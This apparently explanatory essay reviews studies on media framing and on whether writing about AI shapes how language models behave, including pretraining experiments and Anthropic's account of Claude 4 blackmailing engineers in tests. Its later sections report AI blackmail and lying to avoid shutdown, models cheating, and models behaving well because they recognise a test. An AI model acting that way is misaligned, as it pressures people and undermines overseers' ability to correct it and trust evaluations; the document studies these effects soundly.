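A news article can also change how people judge a technology. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work beside people in factories. Each article was positive or negative about safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. Serious injuries could fall by 30% according to the positive safety article and rise by 30% according to the negative one. Participants rated their article and then the robots in general.

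The framing accounted for about 38% of the variation in ratings of the articles, but only 5% of the variation in ratings of the robots. People who read a positive article gave the robots 61.4 out of 100 for safety, compared with 55.8 among those who read a negative one. (The paper calls this measure "perceived risks", but judging by the questions, a higher score means safer.) The scores were 64.8 and 62.8 for benefits, and 60.0 and 56.8 for overall value. Readers can rate an article as negative just by noticing that it contains bad news, but to change their minds about robots they have to believe the article and give it some weight against everything else they have heard. A researcher who measured only reactions to the article would have greatly overestimated its influence on views of robots.

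Even the small effect on the robots' ratings may not come from framing in the strict sense, because the articles differed in their facts as well as their emphasis. Someone who reads that injuries will rise by 30% has a reason to think robots are dangerous. The Kahneman and Tversky experiment on the 600 patients was a purer test, because both descriptions of the programme meant the same thing. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge this difference and recommend a study with logically identical descriptions. They also measured opinions only once, straight after a single article, so the effect could have vanished by the next day. Similar articles repeated over years might have a much larger effect, or rival articles might cancel them out.

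Campaigners want to know which messages work. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children scored highest. Existential risk scored lowest overall, below inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

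The survey measures only which messages people prefer over others, so a low score for existential risk doesn't mean those messages have no effect. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only survey choices. Treating those choices as evidence of what people will do is the attitudinal fallacy. The campaigners also wrote the messages themselves, after arguing from psychological theory that extinction warnings put people off. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down the theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality scored so low that removing it raised the average to zero. The low score for existential risk is more believable because Seismic takes that risk seriously and presumably wanted its warnings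 to work. The score also fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely.

### Text about AI that trains AI

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of mostly public writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, its developers teach it to behave as an assistant. The collection includes writing about films with killer robots and papers about deceptive AI, so a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users want, for example by lying to avoid being shut down.

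With language models, the experimenter can control everything the "reader" has read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version received ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most text about AI and about sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the collection. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma and behaved either badly or well.

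They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios and were not based on the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
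| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing public talk matters, since removing it cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so we can't tell whether the frightening stories were responsible. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change from 45% to 51% is a move towards the 50% that random choice would give, and the extra stories made no difference in the other scenarios. The good examples had the large effect, but there were about 2,800 documents for each covered scenario, so the result is better evidence of what a developer could do on purpose than of what ordinary talk does.

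The differences partly survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on extra bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Training each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they trained each only once and can't say how much the results would vary between runs. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

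Critics had already told the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that its scenario *AI 2027* might cause the behaviour it warned about. (Tice and colleagues drew on the scenario for some of their test questions.) The group replied in *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*, written before the experiment, that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cited an Anthropic study in which documents describing Claude as a cheat made the model more likely to cheat, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. It also argued that one more story would make very little difference, and that if the effect proved serious, companies should filter their data rather than ask everyone to stop discussing AI.

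The new results support much of this reply. The added bad stories, very roughly equivalent to 40,000 novels, had little effect, so a single scenario is unlikely to matter. However, the differences that remained after post-training suggest that pretraining matters more than the group expected, at least in small models with fairly basic post-training. Public talk about AI as a whole may also matter, even if no single story does.

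Anthropic suspects that this happened to Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why Claude 4 blackmailed engineers in tests like the one described to policymakers. They hypothesize that safety training had covered mostly ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely picked up from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories of admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

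The fact that a kind of training reduces misaligned behaviour is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced it to an average of about 1% across three similar tests by training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations weren't stories about AI. A direct test would compare two models whose training text differed only in whether it included fiction about hostile AI.

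News reports of the finding were often less cautious. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now thought fictional stories on the internet were the reason. In October Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause. It also noted that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the blackmail test, which makes their near-zero rates harder to interpret. A model trained on such descriptions may recognise the test and behave well for that reason, so publicity may have made the test less useful.
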